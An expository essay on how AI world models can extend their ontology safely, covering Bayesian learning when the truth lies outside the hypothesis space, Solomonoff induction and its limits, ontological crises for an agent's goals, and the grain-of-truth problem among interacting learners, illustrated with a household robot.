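# Building AI world models that can extend their own ontology safely

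## World models, ontologies and hypothesis spaces

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe, given what it has seen so far and what it might do next. A chess program's world model can be simply the rules of chess, while a delivery robot's must cover pavements, doors and people. A world model's ontology consists of the kinds of things, states and relations it uses to describe the agent's surroundings. An ontology can be too small, as it was for physicists before the late nineteenth century, who had no concept of the electron. Measuring the quantities they already had more carefully would not by itself have supplied one. An AI system in that position has to add a concept, which is different from adjusting the probabilities of things it can already describe. It is also riskier, because the system's predictions, its goals and people's understanding of it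 all rest on the old concepts.

### What a world model contains

Formally, a world model starts with the set of states the world can be in, the set of actions the agent can take and the set of observations it can receive. A transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. An observation rule, p(o | s), gives the probability of observing o in state s. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each state the world might be in. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that classical control, signal processing and reinforcement learning all fit this scheme.

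de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example small enough to write out in full. An agent stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The whole model consists of two four-by-four tables of transition probabilities, one for each action, and a three-by-four table for the observations. From a middle square a single look does not show which of the two it is, though one step to the left will settle the matter. If the corridor turns out to have five squares, nothing in the tables stands for the extra one.

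*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers disagree on what a world model is and what it should predict. Some call video generators world models. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) includes a distribution over rewards in its definition. Here it is more useful to keep rewards and goals out of the world model, because one question is whether an agent's goals survive a change to that model.

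The example from here on is a household robot described by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. A person might ask it for a heated chicken burger. Its model lists objects, places, and predicates such as "at" and "holding". Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up an object, for example, the robot must be where the object is and have an empty hand, and afterwards it is holding the object. Xiao and colleagues assume that the kitchen may contain objects, properties and effects that the model lacks.

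The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. In computer science, Gruber's *Ontology (Definition)* (2008) uses it for the classes, attributes and relationships with which someone models a domain. Gruber notes that these restrict what one can meaningfully state. De Blanc applies the word to the whole model. In the narrower sense, which is more convenient, the ontology is the robot's set of objects, predicates and kinds of effect, and the world model is the ontology plus the rules and probabilities.

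### Hypotheses and probabilities

A learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the rules of its environment. Each hypothesis is a complete description that assigns a probability to any sequence of observations, given the actions taken. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the learner assigns nonzero probability, and the prior is the probability it assigns to each before seeing evidence.

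Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the "+" button on the microwave. A sound button registers 90% of presses and a worn one registers 50%, and the robot's prior is one half for each. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after an observation o:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the robot presses the button and nothing happens. The products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the sound button and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the worn one, so the probability that the button is worn is now 0.25/0.30, or five sixths.

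The robot can predict the next press by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its current probability, instead of choosing one hypothesis. This average is called a mixture. The failed press lowered the mixture's probability that a press registers from 70% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) to about 57%.

To compare world models, we need to measure how bad their predictions are. The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half and two bits if it was one quarter. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the button is worn but the robot predicts as though it were sound, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), about 0.74 bits per press. For the opposite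 mistake, it is about 0.53 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. If a model gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) notes that a mixture that includes the true description with prior weight w never gives a sequence less than w times its true probability. The total KL divergence, over any number of predictions, is therefore at most log₂(1/w). For the worn button, with its prior of one half, the robot's total expected excess loss is at most one bit, however often it presses. This bound requires w to be greater than zero, in which case learning theorists say that the prior has a grain of truth and that the problem is realizable. If w is zero, the problem is non-realizable, and the predictions may never come to match the world.

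Putting every possible description into the hypothesis space does not avoid the problem, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an online introduction to an alternative theory of learning, gives two reasons why. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can do well in every conceivable environment, so a learner has to leave some environments out. An agent also cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and a full description of the real world would take more, because the world contains the agent and much else.

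### Four kinds of ignorance

A robot may not know whether a burger is in the fridge or the freezer. This is uncertainty about the state of the world, which the robot can resolve by opening a door.

The robot may also know that each press of "+" adds time without knowing whether a press adds ten seconds or thirty. Here it knows the form of the rule but not the value of one number in it, a parameter. Or the robot may be unsure whether "+" adds time or raises the power, which are different transition rules and so different hypotheses. The line between a parameter and a hypothesis is mostly a matter of convenience, since a rule with its number filled in is itself a complete description. The state differs from both because it changes from moment to moment, whereas in Zhu's formulation the environment stays fixed for a whole episode. But de Blanc suggests that one could combine several models into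 a single larger one, so that uncertainty about the model becomes uncertainty about the state. The robot can therefore handle uncertainty about states, parameters and hypotheses in the same way, by listing the possibilities and using Bayes' rule to update their probabilities.

Now the robot puts a steel spoon down near a magnetic knife strip, and the spoon jumps to the strip. In the robot's model, an object moves only when the gripper carries it or when it falls. The model has no variable for magnetism, so it includes no hypothesis about magnets, however improbable, that evidence could make more likely. The closest available explanations are a slipping gripper and a faulty camera, and seeing more spoons jump will only shift probability between those two.

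Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. One of their examples is the early industrialists, who could not consider a global greenhouse effect in their decisions because it was beyond the science of their time. Statisticians have their own terms, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) credits to Bernardo and Smith (1994). A problem is M-closed if one of the candidate models is true. It is M-complete if the true model exists but is not among the candidates, and M-open if, in addition, nobody can write it down. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) defines M-open more strictly, as a case where nobody can even conceive of the true mechanism, and notes that usage varies. The category also depends on whose knowledge is considered. In the spoon example, an engineer who left magnetism out to save computing time faces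 an M-complete problem, while the robot in the same kitchen faces an M-open one.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes coming to believe in a particular entity, such as a dog called Fido, from coming to believe in a whole class of entities. Finding an unexpected plate in the second fridge seems to be the first kind, but whether a model can already express the discovery depends on how its hypothesis space was set up, as well as on what was found. A model with a fixed list of objects can't represent even one more plate, whereas a model that allows for unlisted plates can.

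### New names and new concepts

A model can gain new words without extending its ontology. Suppose the robot's owner introduces the word "served" for a burger that is hot and on the desk. This is a definitional extension, a new name for a combination of old terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two tests that logicians apply to such definitions. Conservativeness requires that any statement in the old language that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it. Eliminability requires that every statement containing the new term be equivalent to one without it. In probabilistic terms, every old statement must keep its probability, and "the burger is served" must have exactly the same probability as "the burger is hot and on the desk".

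Defining a new word leaves a learner's predictions unchanged only if its prior also stays the same, and the prior can change in learners that favour short descriptions. The universal prior that Li and Teng discuss roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A new word can shorten some descriptions, so a learner that recalculates its prior in the enlarged language may change its predictions.

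"Magnetic" fails the eliminability test because no combination of "at", "holding" and the robot's other terms is equivalent to it. The robot could name the set of objects that have jumped so far, but that name would imply nothing about a new steel pan, and the old transition rule would still predict that the listed objects stay where they are. A real extension gives each object a new property and adds to the transition rule a pull on magnetic objects near the strip. From here on, "ontology extension" means a change of this kind, which adds descriptions to the hypothesis space that the old terms could not express.

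Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways an agent's possibilities can grow, using the example of a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. When the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, a possibility appears that is inconsistent with all the old ones, which they call expansion. When the tenant realises that interest rates might rise, the old possibilities split into finer ones, which they call refinement. Adding magnetism to the robot's model does both. Each old state splits according to which objects are magnetic, and a new state appears in which a spoon hangs from the strip with nothing beneath it.

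A model may predict something without describing it directly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The agent can still account for the results of quantum experiments by supposing that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. Its predictions may be fine, but the carbon atoms in its model do not correspond to the carbon atoms in the world. An agent whose hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs has a related problem. Its hypothesis space is vast, but the programs share no vocabulary in which to look for a carbon atom. Low log loss is therefore weak evidence that an ontology is adequate for anything besides prediction.

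### What "safely" asks for

We call an extension safe if it preserves the old model's successful predictions and the meaning of the agent's goals, and if people can check the change before the agent takes irreversible actions based on it.

When a world model extends its ontology, it needs to preserve only the predictions that were already successful. A robot that learns the concept of magnetism should change its predictions about steel spoons, but its predictions about china cups should stay about as good as they were. Log loss on past cases tests this directly, and a robot that began to expect cups to fly off the counter would fail.

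Goals are harder to test in this way. De Blanc treats a goal as a function that assigns a value to each state in the agent's ontology, so the goal may be undefined once the states change. He calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose the owner wants the knives put away, and the robot's model represents this as "in the drawer or lying on the rack". A knife hanging from the magnetic strip is neither, and physics does not determine whether the owner would count it as put away. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) similarly notes that a model which recovers the full state can serve many tasks, provided that those tasks are defined within its state space.

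Xiao and colleagues warn of silent failures, in which a robot carries out a plan even though its model is wrong about an object or the effect of an action. Their system therefore stores each addition as a hypothesis whose truth is unknown, usually with a condition for testing it. For example, the robot must be at the second fridge with the door open to check whether there is a plate inside. This helps guard against false additions, but it has gaps. The system treats an addition as true if it has no test condition, and a vision-language model evaluates the tests with no person involved. Some tests can also cause damage, possibly permanent, such as running a microwave with a spoon inside to test a new concept of metal.

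A robot that never changed its ontology would satisfy all three demands, but it would still wrongly attribute its failures to its gripper. The demands limit how a model may be extended, and an extension is justified only if it also describes something the old model missed.

People can read the list of predicates in a model like the one Xiao and colleagues use, but a trained neural network has no such list. Zhu suggests that language models may acquire implicit representations of the world from predicting text. Li and Teng explain that a network trained to perfection on log loss would predict exactly like a Bayesian mixture over the sources of its training data. Nobody wrote down the hypotheses in that mixture or the terms the network uses to represent them.

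*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which reliably achieves goals of several steps must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that an outsider can recover them from the agent's choices alone. If a transition's true probability is one half, the choices of an agent that performs optimally on all goals of up to 51 steps determine the value to within 0.1. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, and the method poses goals in terms of states that the experimenter has already listed. It therefore recovers the agent's knowledge in the experimenter's ontology and does not show what terms the network itself uses. De Blanc had already pointed out that programmers can normally understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent has learned from experience.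 *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that human and AI concepts will differ little for chairs and dogs but greatly in theoretical physics and mathematics, where an advanced system would have the most reason to invent new concepts.

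## What a Bayesian learner does when the truth is outside its hypothesis space

A robot whose model lacks magnetism can keep applying Bayes' rule to observations of jumping spoons indefinitely, and the rule has no stopping condition. It is easier to understand what the robot ends up believing after looking at the case where Bayesian learning works, because part of the guarantee from that case still holds when the truth is outside the hypothesis space.

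### When one hypothesis is true

With natural logarithms, which are more convenient from here on, the bound of log₂(1/w) bits on a mixture's total expected excess log loss becomes ln(1/w) nats, a nat being about 1.44 bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives it from the fact that the mixture's probability for a sequence x is at least as large as any one term in its sum:

M(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢhᵢ(x)

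Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln hᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the learner's total log loss on x, and −ln hᵢ(x) is the loss from predicting with hypothesis i alone. The inequality holds for every sequence and every hypothesis, true or false. If hypothesis i is true, averaging the inequality over the sequences it generates gives the bound on KL divergence. So if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most 13.8 nats in expectation, however long the learner goes on predicting.

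*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that the expected sum of the squared errors in the learner's probabilities is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability the learner gave the truth. Since this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. If w were one half, the learner should expect to be off by more than ten percentage points fewer than 70 times.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If a learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, then with probability one its probabilities for all future events, however remote, come uniformly close to the true ones. A mixture meets this condition if it gives the truth any weight at all. Two learners with different priors will therefore come to agree if neither has ruled out the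 truth.

Good predictions lead to good decisions here, since *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that a learner who acts on the mixture does very well for any bounded measure of loss. But when agents' actions affect what they see, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that their predictions merge with the truth only for the course of action they actually follow. For example, a robot that never runs the microwave with a spoon inside may stay wrong about what would happen if it did.

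### When every hypothesis is false

The inequality above still holds if we remove the truth from the hypothesis space, so the learner's total loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of its best hypothesis. But that hypothesis may now do worse than the truth by a fixed amount per observation, and then the learner's excess loss over the truth grows without limit.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the probability goes. Suppose that there are finitely many hypotheses and that the observations are independent draws from a true distribution P. Each observation x adds ln(h₁(x)/h₂(x)) to the log odds between two hypotheses. By the law of large numbers, the average addition tends to

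D(P‖h₂) − D(P‖h₁)

where D(P‖h) is the KL divergence from predicting with h when P is true. If h₁ is closer to the truth in this sense, the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to the number of observations, and the odds grow exponentially. The learner becomes certain of the closest hypothesis, though it is false. When several hypotheses are equally close, the probability ends up somewhere among them, and Berk gives an example in which it never settles. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theorem to much larger hypothesis spaces, under extra conditions.

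Take a fair coin, and a learner that considers only two hypotheses: the coin lands heads 20% of the time, or it lands heads 70% of the time. Each has a prior of one half. The divergences are

D(P‖0.2) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223 nats

D(P‖0.7) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats

The difference is 0.136 nats per toss. After 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, the log odds are 13.6, so the learner favours the 70% hypothesis by about 800,000 to 1. About one run of 100 tosses in ten has 43 heads or fewer, which leaves the learner favouring the 20% hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses, this happens in fewer than one run in ten thousand.

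Before the first toss, the learner's mixture gave heads a probability of 45%, which is nearly right. Learning took it to 70%.

Odds of 800,000 to 1 between two false hypotheses can't measure how likely either is to be true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another way to interpret them. Bayes' rule gives the distribution over hypotheses that minimises expected log loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior, even when the model is wrong. On that interpretation, the odds show which hypothesis fits the data better, taking the prior into account. Jewson adds that more data will overcome a poor prior but generally won't correct a wrong model.

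If the hypotheses are instead 30% and 70%, they are equally far from the truth. Each head adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 to the log odds for 70%, and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which puts the odds at 4,800 to 1 or more for one of the hypotheses. The walk is also certain to keep returning to zero, so the learner becomes nearly sure of one false hypothesis, loses that confidence, and later becomes nearly sure of the other. These swings tend to get wider. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same effect with 20% and 80%. They mention a conjecture that it causes overconfident conclusions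 in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees.

Adding hypotheses doesn't help if they all share a false assumption. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that allows for every possible bias of a coin but assumes the tosses are independent. The tosses come up one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner's probability of heads follows the running frequency, which swings between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't appear in the next run. Berk's theorem doesn't apply, since the tosses aren't independent draws, and there is no best bias for the learner to settle on.

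A missing concept can also spoil the household robot's good predictions. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its gripper. If the gripper is sound, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an object ends up somewhere the robot didn't put it. If the gripper is loose, the chance is one in a hundred, but the loose-gripper hypothesis predicts everything else worse, by 0.1 nats per event. Each time a spoon jumps, the log loss is about 16 nats higher under the sound-gripper hypothesis than under the loose-gripper one. Once jumps make up more than about one event in 160, the loose-gripper hypothesis is closer to the truth in KL divergence, and the robot will become certain of it. Its predictions about china cups then get worse, although nothing about the cups has changed. Jewson describes the general problem that log loss goes to infinity as the probability assigned to what happened goes to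 zero, so a few outliers can decide which hypothesis counts as closest.

### An experiment with linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for this kind of failure in linear regression. In their main experiment, each data point had 50 input variables, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The learner averaged over models that used no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on up to all 50. All the models assumed that the noise had the same variance at every point.

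The data violated that assumption. A fair coin decided whether each point was ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero. The easy points look harmless because the correct regression function passes exactly through them. The model with four inputs and the right coefficients was still the closest to the truth in KL divergence and had the smallest expected squared error.

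Even so, the learner's average squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. It put most of its probability on models with far too many inputs, and it was overconfident about its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 input variables than with 50. In a control experiment without easy points, the learner did very well, and the extra inputs made no visible difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the learner would never recover with infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

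The learner's squared error was poor, but its log loss was excellent, so the result is consistent with the bound on log loss. For about the first 100 points, its log loss was lower than that of the best single model. A version of the experiment with polynomial curves shows how. At zero, where half the data lay, the mixture's predictions had a very small variance, which greatly improved its log loss. Elsewhere its average prediction was off, but this worsened its log loss by less than the improvement at zero. No single model could do the same, because each has one variance for all points. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Under the learner's own assumptions, the lead it had after about 90 points had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰.

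Their repair is to make the learner respond less to evidence. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

P(h | x) ∝ P(x | h)^η × P(h)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never learns. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values on the data seen so far. For each value, it computes the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, which removes the advantage of mixing. It then picks the value with the smallest total loss. In the polynomial version it chose about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method or by cross-validation with log loss failed.

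Grünwald and van Ommen say that they chose the data to be nasty, and that whether similar things happen with real data needs more study. When the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero, the effects were smaller but persisted. The experiment still shows that a learner can go badly wrong for a long time even when its hypothesis space contains the correct regression function and is wrong only about the noise.

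A lower learning rate would not rescue the learner in the first coin example. With η = 0.5, the odds after 100 tosses fall from 800,000 to 1 to about 900 to 1. But Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that such a learner still becomes certain of the same false hypothesis, only more slowly. They study a different cautious rule:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

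Here γ shrinks as the data accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations. Under this rule the learner's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. For the coin, that mixture gives the 20% hypothesis a weight of 0.4 and the 70% hypothesis a weight of 0.6, so the probability of heads is exactly one half.

However, caution can also keep an agent from becoming certain of the truth. In one of their examples, a signal is high two thirds of the time in the true state of the world, but the agent thinks it is high nine tenths of the time in that state and one tenth of the time in the only other state. A Bayesian agent becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious one stops at a probability of 17/24. No rule for weighting existing hypotheses can reach a truth that lies outside all their mixtures. If a learner's only hypotheses were that a coin lands heads 60%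 or 70% of the time, it could never predict a fair coin correctly.

### Why close predictions can lead to bad decisions

Suppose someone offers the learner with the 20% and 70% hypotheses a bet on every toss. The learner wins £1 on heads and loses £1.50 on tails. Once it is certain of 70%, it expects to gain 25p per toss, so it accepts, but it actually loses 25p per toss on average. The losses won't change its belief, because it has already counted the tails as evidence and 70% still fits the tosses better than 20%. A learner that was certain of 20% would correctly turn the bet down, even though its belief is further from the truth in KL divergence.

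KL divergence doesn't depend on what the agent will use its probabilities for. When the truth is in the hypothesis space, this hardly matters in the long run, since the predictions become right for every purpose. When it isn't, some of the learner's predictions must stay wrong, and minimizing log loss determines which ones. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants low log loss, and recommend SafeBayes for people who care about squared error. The robot's task is less clear-cut. Once it is certain that its gripper is loose, it might squeeze harder and crack the cups.

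Even perfect predictions of the next observation may not be enough for planning. The cautious learner, with its weights of 40% and 60%, assigns exactly the right probability to any single toss. But if it uses those weights to plan further ahead, treating the coin's bias as fixed, it will give ten heads in a row a probability of 1.7%, when the true figure is 0.1%.

An agent's actions also affect what it observes, and therefore what it believes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents who update a wrong model by Bayes' rule and act on the resulting beliefs. It notes that their actions sometimes never converge.

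### Would a universal prior solve the problem?

One obvious response is to make the hypothesis space so large that nothing is missing. Ray Solomonoff proposed something like this in 1964: a mixture over every distribution that a computer program can generate. The mixture would include magnetism and every other computable law of physics. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if the shortest program for the true distribution μ is K(μ) bits long, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about K(μ) × ln 2. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent built on the same mixture. It considers all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

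This is a serious reply, since a robot with such a prior would eventually predict the spoons without anyone adding a concept, but that may take a long time. If the shortest program for the robot's surroundings has a billion bits, the bound allows about 700 million nats of excess log loss, and it doesn't limit when the errors occur or how much damage they do.

A worse difficulty is that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a simple version. For any learner that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the learner's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it assigned a probability of at most one half. The learner loses at least ln 2 nats on every bit, so its total loss grows without bound.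 But the sequence is computable because the learner is, and a short program (the learner's own code plus the rule for choosing bits) predicts it perfectly. If the learner had assigned that program any positive weight w, its total loss could never have exceeded ln(1/w), so its hypothesis space must have left the program out.

The sequence that Putnam's construction produces can be simple. For a learner that allows every bias of a coin but assumes independent tosses, it can be tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, and the learner never learns to predict the alternation.

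Solomonoff's approach, as Leonid Levin made it rigorous, tries to avoid Putnam's argument by also admitting programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list all of these programs, and it can approximate the mixture's probability for any sequence from below, with each estimate at least as good as the last. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that the ratio can't be approximated in this way. The estimates of the ratio do converge, but the robot can never tell how close they are. It has to act eventually, and if it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop calculating, it is a computable learner again and Putnam's argument applies. AIXI has the same problem, and because it is incomputable, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

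Defenders of the approach treat Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard, which real systems approximate better as they get more computing power. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine (the programming language that fixes which programs are short) that makes the method count as an approximation. The advice to approximate the predictor then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. That is still sensible, but Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a standard Bayesian permanently assigns probability zero to any hypothesis formulated later.

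Putnam's argument proves that every computable learner has gaps, but not that our world falls into one, because his sequences come from an adversary who knows how the learner predicts, and nature isn't like that. The case that our world does fall into one rests on the other problem, that the world takes more computation than any learner inside it has. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether this matters, because a learner can sometimes test hypotheses that it cannot compute in general. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest group in a network whose members are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But in a network of n points that are all linked, the answers are n and 1, so a single query settles which function it is. Someone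 replying in the same discussion grants the point but considers such cases contrived, and finds it extremely implausible that people could specify a hypothesis space that contains an exact description of the universe and that a machine could feasibly learn from. That seems right for a household robot, and more so for a system that does physics.

If someone could run Solomonoff's predictor, it would predict that the spoon will jump to the strip, but it might have no variable for magnetism that its owner could inspect or mention in an instruction. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, and that identifying the true environment is of no interest. Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that the same predictor can be expressed as a weighted mixture of hypotheses or as a universal machine fed with random input, where the randomness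 can come from many different distributions. The predictions alone therefore don't determine how to divide the world into things and properties.

Choosing a universal machine still involves choosing concepts. A built-in command for magnetic attraction would shorten the program for the kitchen and so raise its starting weight. Any two universal machines can imitate each other using a constant number of extra bits, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone has to choose the machine, and the arguments for one machine over another look much like arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

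## Hypothesis spaces that must contain other reasoners

Suppose the household robot shares its kitchen with a second robot, and both often need the microwave. The first robot's beliefs about magnets don't affect whether a spoon jumps to the magnetic strip. But its beliefs about the second robot affect how it acts, and the second robot reacts to those actions. To contain the truth, the first robot's hypothesis space must include a hypothesis in which the second robot is a learner forming beliefs about the first.

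### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists study such cases as repeated games. In every round, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices, then receives a payoff that depends on all of them. A strategy specifies the probability of each action after any history of play. A player's best response is a strategy that maximises its expected total payoff given its beliefs about the others, with later payoffs counting for less. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

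*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that Bayesian players can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player knows its own payoffs and has a prior over the others' strategies. If that prior has a grain of truth, which here means it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the player's predictions merge with the truth, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Since every player also chooses a best response to its predictions, play ends up close to an equilibrium.

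Prediction is difficult here because the strategies a player has to predict are best responses to other players' priors. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the class. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium meets the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive probability to each member.

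*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why enlarging a class that fails may not help. Suppose player 1's best response lies outside the class that player 2 considers. Player 2 can add it, but giving it some probability changes player 2's beliefs, so player 2's own best response may change to a strategy that player 1 doesn't consider. If player 1 adds that strategy, its best response may change too, leaving player 2's class too small again. The players need a fixed point, a class that already contains every best response to beliefs over its members.

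In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, as AIXI is. When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, so this can't hold for both.

### A small class that succeeds

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of grim-trigger strategies is enough. The strategy g₁₀, for instance, cooperates until round 10 and then defects forever, but if the opponent defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The class has one such strategy for every round, plus g∞, which never defects first. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

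Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best response is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all, and the class contains a strategy for each choice. The class therefore contains the best response for any prior.

Suppose each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10%, and a player thinks its opponent's strategy is either g₁₀ or g∞. In round 9, defecting is worth 14 (5 now and 1 in every later round), while continuing to cooperate is worth 30 against g∞ and 11.1 against g₁₀. The player should cooperate if it thinks g∞ is more than about 15% likely, and otherwise defect, which makes its own strategy g₉. Two Bayesian players of this kind end up either cooperating forever or both defecting forever from some round on.

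Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, means the class no longer contains every best response. Suppose a player gives g₁₀ a probability of about 80% and tit-for-tat nearly all the rest. With the payoffs above, its best response is to defect in round 9 and then cooperate in round 10, giving up a payoff of 1 to find out whether the opponent will forgive. Neither tit-for-tat nor any grim-trigger strategy does this.

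### Matching pennies and the impossibility results

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player A wins if the sides match, and player B wins if they differ. If either player is predictable, the other can exploit that, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to show each side with probability 1/2.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) explains what goes wrong with a natural prior for this game. Each player believes that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. Suppose A starts with a uniform prior over the bias and sees B show six heads and four tails. A now gives B's next move a 7/12 probability of being heads and, being rational, shows heads with certainty. A is therefore not tossing a coin of any fixed bias, so its strategy lies outside B's hypothesis space. B may put the chance that A shows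 heads at 60% when it is 100%. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still approach one half, so the play might look like equilibrium to an outside observer, although neither player ever learns to predict the other.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the trouble is not specific to this prior. His theorem, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) state it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who sticks to one action can be exploited. For these games, no class of strategies satisfies four conditions at once:

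- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see if A's best response is deterministic. The class then also contains a strategy for B that always shows the side A won't show. If B uses it, A loses every round. But B's strategy is in the class, so A should learn to predict it and start winning.

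Foster and Young suppose that each player's payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones, by random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution before play starts and then fixed. Each player is perfectly rational, knows only its own payoffs, and learns only from the actions it observes. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the players' priors are, and even if they don't use Bayes' rule.

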